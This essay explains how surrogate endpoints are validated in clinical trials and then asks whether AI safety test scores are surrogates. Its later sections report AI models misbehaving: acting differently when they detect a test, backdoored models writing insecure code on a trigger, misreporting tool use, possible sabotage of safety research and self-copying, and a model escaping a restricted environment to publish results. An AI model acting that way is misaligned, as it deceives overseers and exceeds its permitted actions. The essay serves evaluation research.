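The equation can even hold for a misleading surrogate. Buyse and Molenberghs construct an example in which a marker is low, medium or high, and 20%, 50% or 80% of patients at those respective levels have the outcome, whether or not they are treated. A group of 500 treated patients has 100 more at the low level, 100 more at the high level and 200 fewer in the middle than a group of 500 untreated patients. The treatment has changed the marker, and the marker predicts the outcome equally well in both groups. But 280 patients in each group have the outcome, so the treatment has not changed the overall rate.

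### The proportion of the effect explained

Since nobody could prove that a surrogate captured the whole effect of a treatment, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin suggested in 1992 that researchers estimate how much of the effect it captured. Let β be the treatment's effect on the outcome, and β_S the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. The proportion explained is

PE = (β − β_S) / β

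A value of 1 means no effect remains after the adjustment, as Prentice required, and a value of 0 means the surrogate explains none of the effect. Freedman and colleagues proposed accepting a surrogate only if the lower end of the confidence interval was above a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.75.

In the interferon trial, β, the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, fell from 0.66 to 0.36 after adjustment for the surrogate, so the surrogate explained about 45% of the harm. The 95% confidence interval ran from −30% to 435%. With ten times as many patients and the same results, it would still have run from 22% to 75%. Intervals this wide are not unusual. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) gives an estimate of 51% for progression-free survival in advanced colorectal cancer, with an interval from −497% to 599%.

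The intervals are so wide because the measure divides by β, the treatment's effect on the outcome, which trials usually estimate imprecisely. A trial that estimated β precisely would already have answered the medical question, making the surrogate unnecessary. The measure can also exceed 1, so it isn't really a proportion. This happens whenever adjusting for the surrogate reverses the sign of the effect, as in Molenberghs's estimate of 134% for ovarian cancer.

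According to Buyse and Molenberghs, part of the trouble is that the proportion explained mixes two separate quantities. The first is how closely the surrogate and the outcome are associated in patients who receive the same treatment. This association was very strong in the interferon trial, where patients who had lost two lines at six months had about 18 times the odds of losing three lines by one year. The second is the size of the treatment's effect on the outcome relative to its effect on the surrogate. The estimate of this ratio was 0.94, which looks excellent, but its interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15. Molenberghs remarks that estimating the ratio from one trial amounts to fitting a line through a single point.

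### Comparing effects across many trials

More points require more trials. Buyse, Molenberghs and others therefore developed a method that pools the records of individual patients from many randomised trials. For patient *j* in trial *i*, the basic model is

S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + ε_Sij

Y_ij = μ_Yi + β_i Z_ij + ε_Yij

Here α_i is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in trial *i*, and β_i is its effect on the outcome. The μ terms are the averages without treatment, and the ε terms are the differences between each patient's results and the model's predictions.

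Individual-level validity means that the surrogate and the outcome are linked within patients, and the correlation between a patient's two ε terms measures the strength of that link. Trial-level validity means that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. You could see this by plotting each trial as a point, with α_i on the horizontal axis and β_i on the vertical, and checking how close the points lie to a line. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β_i that the trials' surrogate results account for. It is 1 if those results predict the effect on the outcome perfectly and 0 if they don't help predict it at all.

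A surrogate can be good at predicting a patient's outcome but poor at predicting a treatment's effect on that outcome. Some patients with operable breast cancer receive drugs before surgery, and if the surgeon then finds no cancer left, doctors call this a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a pooled analysis in which patients with a complete response had less than half the risk of a recurrence or other serious event (hazard ratio 0.44). But when the researchers compared treatments, the effect on complete responses barely predicted the effect on those events (trial-level R² 0.03).

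| Cancer | Surrogate | Outcome | Trials | Trial-level R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operable breast cancer, drugs before surgery | Pathological complete response | Event-free survival | 12 | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Early HER2-positive breast cancer, drugs after surgery | Disease-free survival | Overall survival | 8 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Advanced colorectal cancer, older trials | Progression-free survival | Overall survival | 10 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
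| Advanced colorectal cancer, larger and more recent analysis | Progression-free survival | Overall survival | 22 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |

Buyse and colleagues give three explanations for the gap between the two kinds of validity. First, the treatment may affect survival by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Second, patients with less dangerous tumours may do well on both measures regardless of treatment, which creates a correlation that no drug can use to improve survival. Third, doctors act on the surrogate. If a patient still has cancer at surgery, they may treat her more aggressively afterwards. A drug that produces fewer complete responses can then lead to equally good survival, because more of its patients get the extra treatment. Buyse and colleagues consider this arguably the most important explanation, and it can make predictions of survival benefit wrong even when the surrogate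 lies on the causal path.

Critics of the breast cancer analysis objected that it had only 12 trials, which compared very different treatments and mixed several subtypes of the disease. These are fair reasons to doubt that the true R² is as low as 0.03, but they give no reason to believe that it is high. Some critics also argued that the correlation within patients was sufficient by itself, which Buyse and colleagues reject.

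Disease-free survival is a good surrogate for overall survival in HER2-positive breast cancer, and using it could halve the length of a trial. It takes about 6 years for 20% of these patients to have a recurrence or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die. However, the R² of 0.85 between disease-free and overall survival depends on leaving out one outlying trial.

### How good is good enough?

R² has no natural cutoff. Molenberghs shows that even if the new trial and all the earlier trials were infinitely large, the variance of the error in predicting a drug's effect on the outcome would be (1 − R²) times the variance of that effect between trials. The square root of the error variance gives the typical size of the error. Compared with ignoring the surrogate and guessing the average effect of past treatments, the typical error is 39% as large with an R² of 0.85 and 73% as large with an R²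 of 0.46.

Some European assessors do set a cutoff. Under the methods for joint European assessments of new medicines, a company that relies on a surrogate should show a correlation with the clinical endpoint of at least 0.85 (an R² of about 0.72) across several randomised trials. *EU Joint Clinical Assessment*, which describes this threshold, argues that companies may never meet it for rare diseases or for drugs that work in a new way, because the trials they would need don't exist.

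A more practical measure is the surrogate threshold effect, which Molenberghs defines as the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a statistically significant effect on the outcome. As an invented example, suppose that in past trials the effect on survival was about half the effect on progression, both measured as log hazard ratios, and that the 95% prediction interval extends 0.15 on each side of the predicted survival effect. For that interval to exclude zero, a new drug would have to cut the hazard of progression by 26% (a log hazard ratio of −0.30). If the interval were twice as wide, the drug would have to cut the hazard by 45%.

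The threshold is useful because a company can compare it with what similar drugs usually achieve. If the best existing drugs cut the hazard of progression by 30%, a threshold of 26% is demanding but realistic, while a threshold of 45% means that the surrogate is of little use for now. The threshold falls as researchers add trials to the analysis or enrol more patients in the new trial, but only down to a floor set by how much results differ between the past trials.

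Popular surrogates have performed poorly for checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that release a brake on the immune system. Oncologists often assume that tumour response is a valid surrogate for survival because patients whose tumours shrink on these drugs live longer than patients whose tumours don't. DeMets and colleagues discuss an analysis of 24 randomised phase 2 trials, the mid-sized studies that companies run before a definitive trial. The correlation between a drug's effect on tumour response and its effect on survival was 0.57 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89). The correlation between its effect on progression-free survival and its effect on survival was 0.42 (0.04 to 0.81).

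If those correlations are right, knowing a drug's effect on tumour response reduces the typical error in predicting its effect on survival by only about 18%, and knowing its effect on progression-free survival reduces it by 9%. The intervals are very wide, and mid-sized trials measure effects noisily, which obscures any correlation between them. The results therefore don't show that tumour response is useless, but oncologists had more confidence in both surrogates than the evidence justified.

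This is probably because checkpoint inhibitors can control a cancer for a long time, while the usual surrogates mainly measure early effects. DeMets and colleagues suggest measuring how long each patient's tumour stays in response, counting patients who never respond as zero. A drug that doubled both the number of responders and the length of their responses would quadruple this measure but only double the ordinary response rate. The new measure would still be fairly insensitive to harm from off-target effects.

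### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes outcomes worse. This is worse than the vague predictions a weak surrogate gives, because the surrogate predicts the wrong direction of effect. A stronger correlation does not prevent it. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) describes a trial in which the surrogate and the outcome lie exactly on a straight line within each treatment group. If the line is steeper for treated patients, their average surrogate value can be lower than the control group's while their average outcome is higher. When high values of both are bad, the treatment then appears to help patients although it harms them.

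This can happen when the surrogate lumps together things that differ in importance. Adenomas are growths in the bowel, only some of which would develop into cancer. Suppose that 40% of untreated people have adenomas and a quarter of those are dangerous, so that 10% of people have a dangerous one. A drug that mostly prevents the harmless kind might reduce the share of people with adenomas to 30%, with 40% of the remaining adenomas dangerous. Adenomas would then be less common, but 12% of people would have a dangerous one. *A perfect correlate* describes a similar pattern in a trial of finasteride, where fewer men on the drug developed prostate cancer but a larger fraction of the cancers were high-grade. The trial's endpoint was the diagnosis of cancer, so it could not show whether more men would die.

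In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three routes to the paradox. The most familiar is a direct effect, in which the treatment harms patients without acting through the surrogate. Taking oestrogen and progestin together after menopause lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol have less heart disease, but a large randomised trial found that the hormones increased heart attacks and other cardiac events. They probably did so by promoting clotting.

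Confounding can also make a surrogate misleading. If healthier patients have better readings for reasons unrelated to treatment, the marker will correlate with survival even if raising it does nothing or does harm. A drug that raises the marker will then look beneficial when it isn't. Something like this probably happened with epoetin.

In the remaining route, the drug may improve the marker in one set of people while the marker matters only to another set. This route is the least intuitive because it requires neither an off-target effect nor a harmful marker. Among 100 patients, for example, the drug might switch the marker on in 60 who get no benefit from it and switch it off in the 40 who need it to recover.

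| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 60 patients whom the marker cannot help | Marker off, none recover | Marker on, none recover |
| 40 patients who need the marker | Marker on, all recover | Marker off, none recover |
| Share of patients with the marker | 40% | 60% |
| Share of patients who recover | 40% | 0% |

Among untreated patients, everyone with this marker recovers and nobody without it does, so researchers who studied only those patients would consider it an excellent surrogate. They might even show in the laboratory that the marker causes recovery, which is true for 40 of the 100 patients, and that it never harms anyone, which is true for all 100. A trial that measured only the marker would then show an increase from 40% to 60%, even though the drug had prevented every recovery.

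The example also shows that VanderWeele's routes can overlap. The type of patient determines both who has the marker and who can benefit from it, so a statistician could reasonably call the type a hidden confounder. Either way, the Prentice criterion fails completely, because all the untreated patients with the marker recover and none of the treated ones do. But investigators can learn this only by counting recoveries among people who took the drug, which they had hoped to avoid by using a surrogate.

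It would help to know whether the patients whose marker improved were the same ones who benefited, but no trial can show this directly, because nobody can both take a drug and not take it at the same time. Margueritte and colleagues note that even infinitely many randomised trials would not reveal how a drug's effect on the marker correlates with its effect on the outcome within individuals, and that most published criteria have a similar problem. The trial-level approach avoids this problem by using average effects, which randomised trials can measure.

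Statisticians are still working on ways to rule out the paradox. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider a range of ways the unseen individual effects could be related, all consistent with the trial data, and rate a surrogate by its performance in the worst case. The rating shrinks towards zero when the data are compatible with the surrogate pointing the wrong way. They test the method on kidney function, using the change over 18 months as a surrogate for the change over two years. This is an easy test, since the surrogate is an earlier reading of the same quantity. They also cite work from 2020 that found conditions, testable with trial data, under which the average treatment effect cannot reverse.

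### Why validation may not carry over to a new kind of drug

Even the evidence for blood pressure as a surrogate has limits. Manyara and colleagues quote a trial report that justified the surrogate with a meta-analysis of 123 trials and 613,815 participants. That meta-analysis is very strong evidence about the drugs in those trials, but weaker evidence about a drug that lowers blood pressure in a new way.

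The line through the points in a trial-level analysis reflects everything the tested drugs did, including their off-target effects. Suppose every drug in a class slightly damages the kidneys. Each trial's survival result includes the effect of that damage, so the line accounts for it, and predictions for the next drug in the class will be about right. If a drug from another class damages the heart instead, the earlier trials don't reflect that damage. The prediction could then be badly wrong even with an R² of 0.98, because R² measures how well the line fits the drugs already tested.

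Cholesterol predicted the benefit of statins but not the effects of torcetrapib or combined hormone therapy. DeMets and colleagues conclude that validation is specific to a drug or a class of drugs, and warn that it may not apply even to another drug in the same class if the two have different unintended effects. In cancer, they add, what oncologists learned about tumour response from chemotherapy doesn't automatically hold for checkpoint inhibitors, which act on the disease differently. A surrogate validated in adults also may not work in children.

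A surrogate can also become less reliable while the drugs it was validated on stay the same. In advanced colorectal cancer, progression-free survival predicted overall survival well when patients had only one family of drugs available after their cancer progressed. R² then fell from 0.98 to 0.46, which Buyse and colleagues attribute to the growing number of effective later treatments that increasingly determined how long patients lived. The confidence intervals for the two figures don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A regulator that never rechecked the surrogate after validating it would have kept relying on it.

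Surrogates are therefore least reliable for drugs that work in a new way, which are the ones people most want to evaluate quickly. Understanding the biology may help researchers judge whether a new drug is similar enough to the old ones, but the only direct check is a trial of the new drug that measures the outcome.

### Accelerated approval

Regulators can't always wait for such a trial, especially when patients are dying and have no good alternative. In the US, accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease on the basis of an unvalidated surrogate, provided the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit. According to *Confirming Hope*, a policy memo on surrogates from the Federation of American Scientists, the manufacturer must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit, and if it doesn't, the FDA can withdraw approval for that use.

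The FDA in effect accepts more uncertainty now in exchange for a promise to resolve it later. For example, it accepts pathological complete response in breast cancer for accelerated approval but requires evidence of long-term benefit before granting full approval. Buyse and colleagues call this position clinically tenable but statistically ambiguous, because nobody has shown trial-level validity.

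The arrangement works only if later studies confirm that the drug helps patients. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, because a small trial found a small increase in the muscle protein dystrophin. The agency's scientific staff and an advisory committee had recommended against approval. The FDA then approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate. When the Federation's memo appeared, no completed study had confirmed that any of the four drugs helped patients.

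In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The agency again overrode its advisers. The FDA's statistical reviewers had found no association between changes in amyloid and clinical outcomes in the main trials, which was evidence against the surrogate and not just a lack of evidence for it. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, responded by covering drugs of this class only for patients in approved studies, which restored some of the pressure to measure outcomes.

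A confirmatory trial that measures another surrogate may also leave the question unsettled. AJMC's *Concerns persist over reliance on surrogate endpoints in FDA accelerated approvals* reports that researchers who reviewed the non-cancer approvals in 2025 wanted confirmatory trials to address clinical benefit more consistently.

### How much evidence do accepted surrogates have?

Since 2018 the FDA has published a table of the surrogates it has accepted or would accept. *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022) reports that the agency created the table in response to a 2016 law and updates it every six months. The table has more than 200 entries. The Federation of American Scientists complains that it omits the strength of the evidence for each surrogate, and that drug companies treat a listing as an endorsement anyway.

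*Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints* (Jordan, 2024) reports on a search led by Joshua Wallach, an epidemiologist at Emory University, for evidence supporting 37 listed surrogates in 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of the surrogates (59%), the researchers found no published meta-analysis of trials relating the treatment's effect on the surrogate to its effect on any clinical outcome. Few of the other 15 had strong evidence of an association.

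Surrogates used for cancer drugs are no better supported. The Federation cites a review of 15 validation studies that the FDA conducted for cancer drugs. Only one found a strong correlation between the surrogate and overall survival. According to *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval*, the agency relied on surrogates about 194 times in approving cancer drugs between 1992 and 2019. In about a third of those cases, it used the surrogate for the first time in that type of cancer, often with weak or no evidence that the surrogate predicted survival.

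A surrogate may be valid even if no meta-analysis has tested it. Outcome trials may be too few to pool, particularly in rare diseases, and FDA officials say that they also consider biological mechanism, epidemiology and the agency's own analyses of trial data. Some of those analyses may be convincing, but doctors and patients can't check evidence that the agency doesn't publish. Companies also have little incentive to run validation studies once their drug has been approved on the basis of a surrogate, since a bad result would embarrass them and a good one would only confirm the surrogate.

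The gap matters more because regulators accept poorly supported surrogates for traditional approval as well as for accelerated approval, where a confirmatory trial is supposed to follow. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* examined 105 traditional approvals between 2013 and 2023 for drugs that the FDA had designated as breakthrough therapies. In 61 of them (58%), the main trials had only surrogates as primary endpoints. In 10 of those 61, the surrogate was not in the agency's table.

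### Minimal residual disease in myeloma

The most prominent recent addition is minimal residual disease in multiple myeloma, the bone marrow cancer in the BELLINI trial. Minimal residual disease is the small number of cancer cells that may survive treatment when ordinary tests find nothing. Laboratories look for these cells in bone marrow by sorting cells or sequencing DNA, and the endpoint is the share of patients in whom they find none. A more sensitive measure is attractive because myeloma drugs have improved. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA proposes new endpoints for multiple myeloma drug trials* puts response rates to new therapies at over 60%, so it is harder to tell a good drug from a better one by counting ordinary responses.

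In April 2024 the FDA's cancer advisers considered pooled data from many trials and unanimously supported the endpoint for accelerated approval. In January 2026 the agency issued non-binding draft guidance, *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma*. The FDA prefers randomised trials but would also allow companies to use the endpoint in studies without a comparison group, according to RAPS's *Commenters seek clarity, expansion of multiple myeloma accelerated approval draft guidance*. Some commenters wanted the FDA to extend the guidance to other blood cancers. The evidence about drug classes and diseases suggests that the endpoint would need separate validation for those cancers.

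Myeloma drugs are reaching patients while longer-term results are pending. By September 2026 the FDA had granted accelerated approval to iberdomide in combination with two other drugs, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA grants accelerated approval to iberdomide combination for MM* (2026). OncLive's *Iberdomide Plus Daratumumab/Dexamethasone Improves MRD-Negative CR vs DVd in Relapsed/Refractory Myeloma* (2026) gives the first residual-disease results from a phase 3 trial of the combination. Both ordinary and more sensitive tests detected no cancer in 41.1% of patients who received it, compared with 20.7% of those who received a standard combination.

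The investigators were still following patients for progression-free survival. A good result would be reassuring, but it would confirm one surrogate with another, and progression-free survival had looked so promising for venetoclax.

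## Are behavioural safety scores surrogate endpoints?

Whether a behavioural safety score is a surrogate depends on what the evaluators observed and what they want to conclude from it. A safety test is harder to distinguish from the outcome it is meant to predict than a blood pressure reading is from a stroke, because a model that refuses to help build a bomb in a test is doing exactly what its developer wants it to do in use.

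### Sample or substitute?

The case against calling behavioural safety scores surrogates is that developers care about behaviour, and tests observe behaviour. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which ran 24 leading models through 904 scenarios, defends such tests by arguing that a model's values show in what it does under pressure rather than in what it says. On this view, an evaluator is like a factory inspector who switches on 1,000 light bulbs from a large batch. The inspector is checking whether the bulbs work, not measuring a surrogate for it. The failure rate in the sample differs from the rate in the batch only by chance, and testing more bulbs reduces the error.

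The inspector's reasoning works only if the sample is fair, and safety tests are rarely fair samples. Evaluators choose many prompts for their difficulty or danger. The situations they fear most may unfold over weeks, arise once in millions of conversations, or be too dangerous to stage. A test then replaces the situation of concern, and someone has to show that behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in that situation. The model may also behave differently in a test than in real work. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

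*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses "proxy" for the score and "target" for the property the score is supposed to represent. In its definition, the two diverge when the proxy improves while an independent measurement of the target stagnates, worsens or remains uncertain. The last condition is easy to meet. Most developers are uncertain about rare behaviour in use, so nearly any improving score for such behaviour would count as diverging. But the paper is right to require an independent measurement, because without one nobody can tell a good proxy from a bad one.

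Even a perfect record of a model's outputs may not show the outcome, because people decide what to do with them. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a trial in which ordinary users consulted language models about medical conditions. The models identified the condition 95% of the time from complete descriptions written by doctors, and 64% of the time from patients' own descriptions spread over a conversation. Real users with a model's help identified it 34% of the time, no better than people without a model. Raman and colleagues attribute the drop from 64% to 34% to things that no record of conversations can test, such as whether users follow the advice. They caution that this breakdown of the total drop comes from one study. The problem is smaller when a model acts by itself, because its output can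 be the harm, as when an agent deletes a company's files.

### A sample, a simulation and a questionnaire

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the method closest to the inspector's batch of bulbs. OpenAI takes recent conversations between users and an existing model, removes identifying details, and deletes the old model's last reply. The new model writes a replacement, and a grader checks it for faults such as lying about the use of a tool. After release, OpenAI repeats the measurement on real traffic to check the forecast. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if a fault occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, the forecast might have been 15 or about 7.

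Some of the errors are systematic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. The main cause was apparently a mismatch between the replay system and the real product, which replaying more conversations would not fix. They also left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

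These are sampling flaws, like excluding the oldest patients from a heart trial. For fairly common faults, the score measures conduct directly, so it isn't a surrogate in the medical sense. But OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a developer takes a low rate of common faults as evidence that a model will never do something catastrophic, they are using the score as a surrogate for catastrophe.

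To test for rare and dangerous behaviour, evaluators usually have to build a simulation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. The institute simulated a coding assistant deployed within Anthropic, using another model to play the users and the computer systems. The tested model could be asked to prepare training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and sometimes it was the model to be retrained.

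Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, though two often openly refused the work. Their count of confirmed sabotage is a surrogate for the count in real laboratories, and is useful only if it predicts that count. It has an advantage over blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke, because evaluators watch for the same kind of act they fear and only the setting is artificial. That makes the link more plausible, but the link between extra heartbeats and sudden death was plausible too. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught.

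A questionnaire is a less direct measure of conduct. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe one test in which a model is told it is a babysitter and asked to choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. They argue that inferring conduct from such answers requires assuming both that the answers carry over to the same model once a developer has connected it to tools and memory, and that the resulting behaviour carries over from one real situation to another.

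To show how the first assumption could fail, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young imagine asking a model whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced tomorrow. The question includes all the relevant facts and offers a choice between yes and no. An agent in that position would instead see a stream of emails, files and unrelated chat messages. It would have to notice the planned replacement, work out that it could copy itself, and carry out the copying over many steps. To answer the question accurately, a model also has to predict its own behaviour correctly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence against the assumption is preliminary.

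A model's answers to a questionnaire resemble markers such as CD4 counts. They may correlate with good conduct, and they become a surrogate endpoint when a developer uses them in place of conduct to judge whether training worked. The same answers can also be an outcome. For example, if many users ask a chatbot for moral advice, answering moral questions is part of its conduct.

In the FDA's terms, both simulations and questionnaires start as candidate surrogates. To validate one, researchers would need evidence from many training runs that training which improves the score also improves conduct. Any of these scores, including OpenAI's, may also depend on a second surrogate. Surrogate Science, a project that studies stand-in measurements across several fields, describes an AI judge as a proxy for human judgement. In the institute's tests, an AI grader flagged a few apparent acts of sabotage.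 People reviewed a subset of them, and every case they reviewed was a false alarm.

### Two policies that look the same in tests

A model's policy is how likely it is to take each action in each situation. Suppose one model's policy is to always refuse to help with cyberattacks, and another's is to refuse only when something in the conversation suggests a test. If every test contains such a cue, the two models will produce the same results in testing but behave differently in use.

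Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this as a theorem. Write π(a | h, z) for the probability that a model takes action *a* after the conversation so far, *h*, when it has a cue *z* about whether it is in a test. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Evaluators observe behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- Models can have policies that depend on the cue.
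- At least two possible policies agree in every tested situation and differ in some untested one.

If two policies give the same probabilities for every *h* and *z* that can occur in the tests, then any set of test transcripts is as likely under one as under the other. No method of scoring those transcripts can therefore distinguish the policies, however many times the evaluators repeat the tests.

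A model can behave differently in tests and in use without intending to. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent crossing a bridge over lava. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but appear only half the time in use. An agent that had learned to follow the guardrails would pass every test, then fall in when they were missing. Its test results would be identical to those of an agent that understood the danger of lava, or of one that behaved well only when it took the guardrails as a sign of a test.

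The theorem depends mainly on the third assumption. If two policies agree in every test and differ elsewhere, it is unsurprising that tests can't tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as a conditional result, not a universal proof of impossibility. He also trained a small Llama model to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implied. This shows that someone can build such a model on purpose with ordinary training, but how often alignment training produces one by accident is still a question for experiments.

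Tests can still be very informative if policies of this kind are uncommon. Suppose 100 candidate models include 80 safe ones, 15 that misbehave in tests and 5 that misbehave only when they see no sign of a test. Rejecting every model that fails reduces the share of unsafe models from 20% to about 6%. More tests with the same cues won't reduce it further. If the developer instead retrains the 15 failures until they pass, the share of unsafe models depends on whether the retraining makes them safe or teaches them to behave well only when they see the cues.

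The argument weakens if tests contain fewer cues. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a limit on how far behaviour can diverge:

difference in expected harm ≤ B √(2I)

Here B is the greatest harm a single action can do, and I is how much information the model's inputs contain about whether it is being tested. If they contain none, the expected harm is the same in tests and in use.

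How much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use is limited by how well the two can be told apart from what the model sees. Suppose someone shuffles equal numbers of test and real conversations, and the best possible guess from everything the model sees is right 55% of the time. Then no behaviour can be more than 10 percentage points more common in real use than in tests. If the gap were 20 points, an observer could guess "real" whenever the behaviour appeared and "test" otherwise, and would be right 60% of the time. That is impossible, because the behaviour can't give the observer more information about which conversations are real than the model itself had.

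This is reassuring about common faults but not about rare disasters. For a behaviour to occur once in 100,000 real conversations and never in tests, a model needs to guess which is which correctly only 50.0005% of the time. Evaluators could not realistically show that a model's guesses were less accurate than that.

Models recognise some current tests much more easily than others. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as tests, compared with almost 100% of conventional tests. The argument is therefore weak against scores from replayed conversations, at least for this model. In the UK institute's simulation, models were little better than chance at distinguishing ordinary coding tasks from real use, but they could recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the stakes were so high.

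Imitating the software more closely won't remove a cue that comes from the task itself. Souly and colleagues argue that this may matter less than it seems, because a model given the same task in a real laboratory might also suspect a test and behave as it did in the simulation. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the real setting would look no more real than the simulated one. A model deployed for months in an actual company would have much more evidence about where it was.

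A developer could also train the model not to use the cues. Santos-Grueiro tried this on open models with planted faults, such as writing insecure code only when a trigger appeared. The training penalised the model when a probe could identify from its activations which situation it was in. This could suppress the faults without a measured loss of usefulness, but in some cases the probe could still detect the cue, and in others the fault disappeared and then returned as the penalty increased. Barez and colleagues regard behavioural safety measures in general as not robust to deceptive models. This is one reason to look for evidence inside the model, where two different policies must differ somewhere.

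### How training a model differs from giving a drug

Drug companies choose compounds partly by their effect on markers, but the molecule is fixed by the time a trial begins, so torcetrapib's structure could not change during its trials to raise HDL further. Alignment training can adjust billions of weights over thousands of steps to earn better ratings from a reward model, and those ratings may rest on much the same criteria as the final safety test. The developer can then release whichever version scores best. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against treating these optimisation pressures as mathematically equivalent. For instance, picking the best of ten finished models gives far less scope for exploiting a flawed score than thousands of training steps do.

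In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue that AI is unusual because a model can adapt directly to an evaluation. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. They say a model could learn to do the same without anyone telling it to.

Volkswagen is a better precedent for this danger than any drug trial, since a patient's arteries don't function better just because a trial is under way. But Gasser and colleagues overstate how directly models adapt to tests. Running a test doesn't normally change a model's weights. A test can affect the model when a developer trains on the score or uses it to choose between versions, or when test questions leak into the training data, as OpenAI disclosed for GPT-4. A developer can therefore limit this effect by keeping some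 tests out of training. This protection is imperfect, because a team that retrains a model until it passes an audit has optimised for the audit, even if no audit questions enter the training data.

The lack of outcomes makes validation harder still. Researchers could check blood pressure against strokes because trials had recorded thousands of strokes. If no model ever sabotages a laboratory, or if the first to do so causes a disaster, researchers will have no set of outcomes to compare with the scores from simulations. They could check whether simulations predict milder misconduct and assume that the relationship holds for sabotage, but the same kind of extrapolation failed with torcetrapib.

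In other respects AI researchers have a much easier job. A developer can give the same conversation to a model before and after alignment training, thousands of times each, and see which cases improved, whereas no trial can observe the same patient with and without a drug at the same time. If training made a model refuse more test prompts but give worse answers to some real users, this comparison could find the worse answers.

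Evaluators can also change one detail of a test at a time. Souly and colleagues found no difference in the overall refusal rate when they removed the threat that the tested model would be replaced, but a large difference when they changed the purpose of the research. A medical researcher would need a new group of patients for each such comparison. Common failures also show up quickly once many people use a model.

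A million test runs on one model are a million observations of a single treatment. They can establish very precisely how that model behaves in the test, but trial-level validity depends on whether different treatments that improve the score also improve conduct. To test this, researchers need to measure both score and conduct in many separately trained models, and training a leading model is expensive.

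### Do improvements keep matching?

The 2026 talk *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* compares optimising a surrogate to the governor on a steam engine. When the load increases, the engine slows and the governor lets in more steam, which keeps supply matched to demand. A developer who trains on a safety score similarly relies on each improvement in the score bringing a corresponding improvement in conduct. The talk argues that optimisation stops being useful once this correspondence fails, and that the correspondence matters more than the correlation between score and target.

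To see how different the two can be, suppose a developer trains a model in four rounds and somehow knows the true rate of harm in use.

| Training round | Harmful test requests refused | Harmful replies per million in use |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 400 |
| 1 | 80% | 200 |
| 2 | 95% | 60 |
| 3 | 99% | 60 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 90 |

Across the five rows, the correlation between refusals and harm is −0.98, but its strength comes from the early rounds. The third round achieved nothing in use, and the fourth made the model worse. Perhaps the model learned to recognise harmful requests in the early rounds and the test designers' phrasing in the last. The correlation is therefore little help in deciding whether to run a fifth round.

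Trial-level validity also emphasises changes, but the talk's argument adds that gains in the score must continue to accompany gains in conduct as developers keep optimising for the score. Evidence from weakly optimised models may not apply to a model trained much harder on the same score, so a developer would have to keep checking. Gasser and colleagues want evaluation bodies to review regularly whether their measures still correlate with the behaviour of interest, and to let tests expire unless someone revalidates them. Expiry dates are sensible, but by the talk's argument reviewers should ask whether recent gains in the score came with gains in conduct, because a correlation can stay high well after the two have stopped improving together.

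Checking a surrogate requires some measurement of the conduct it was supposed to stand in for. A developer can get that measurement from limited use if the failures happen often enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During an internal evaluation, the company told the model to post some results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, then published the results on GitHub. The company's existing tests had missed failures of this type.

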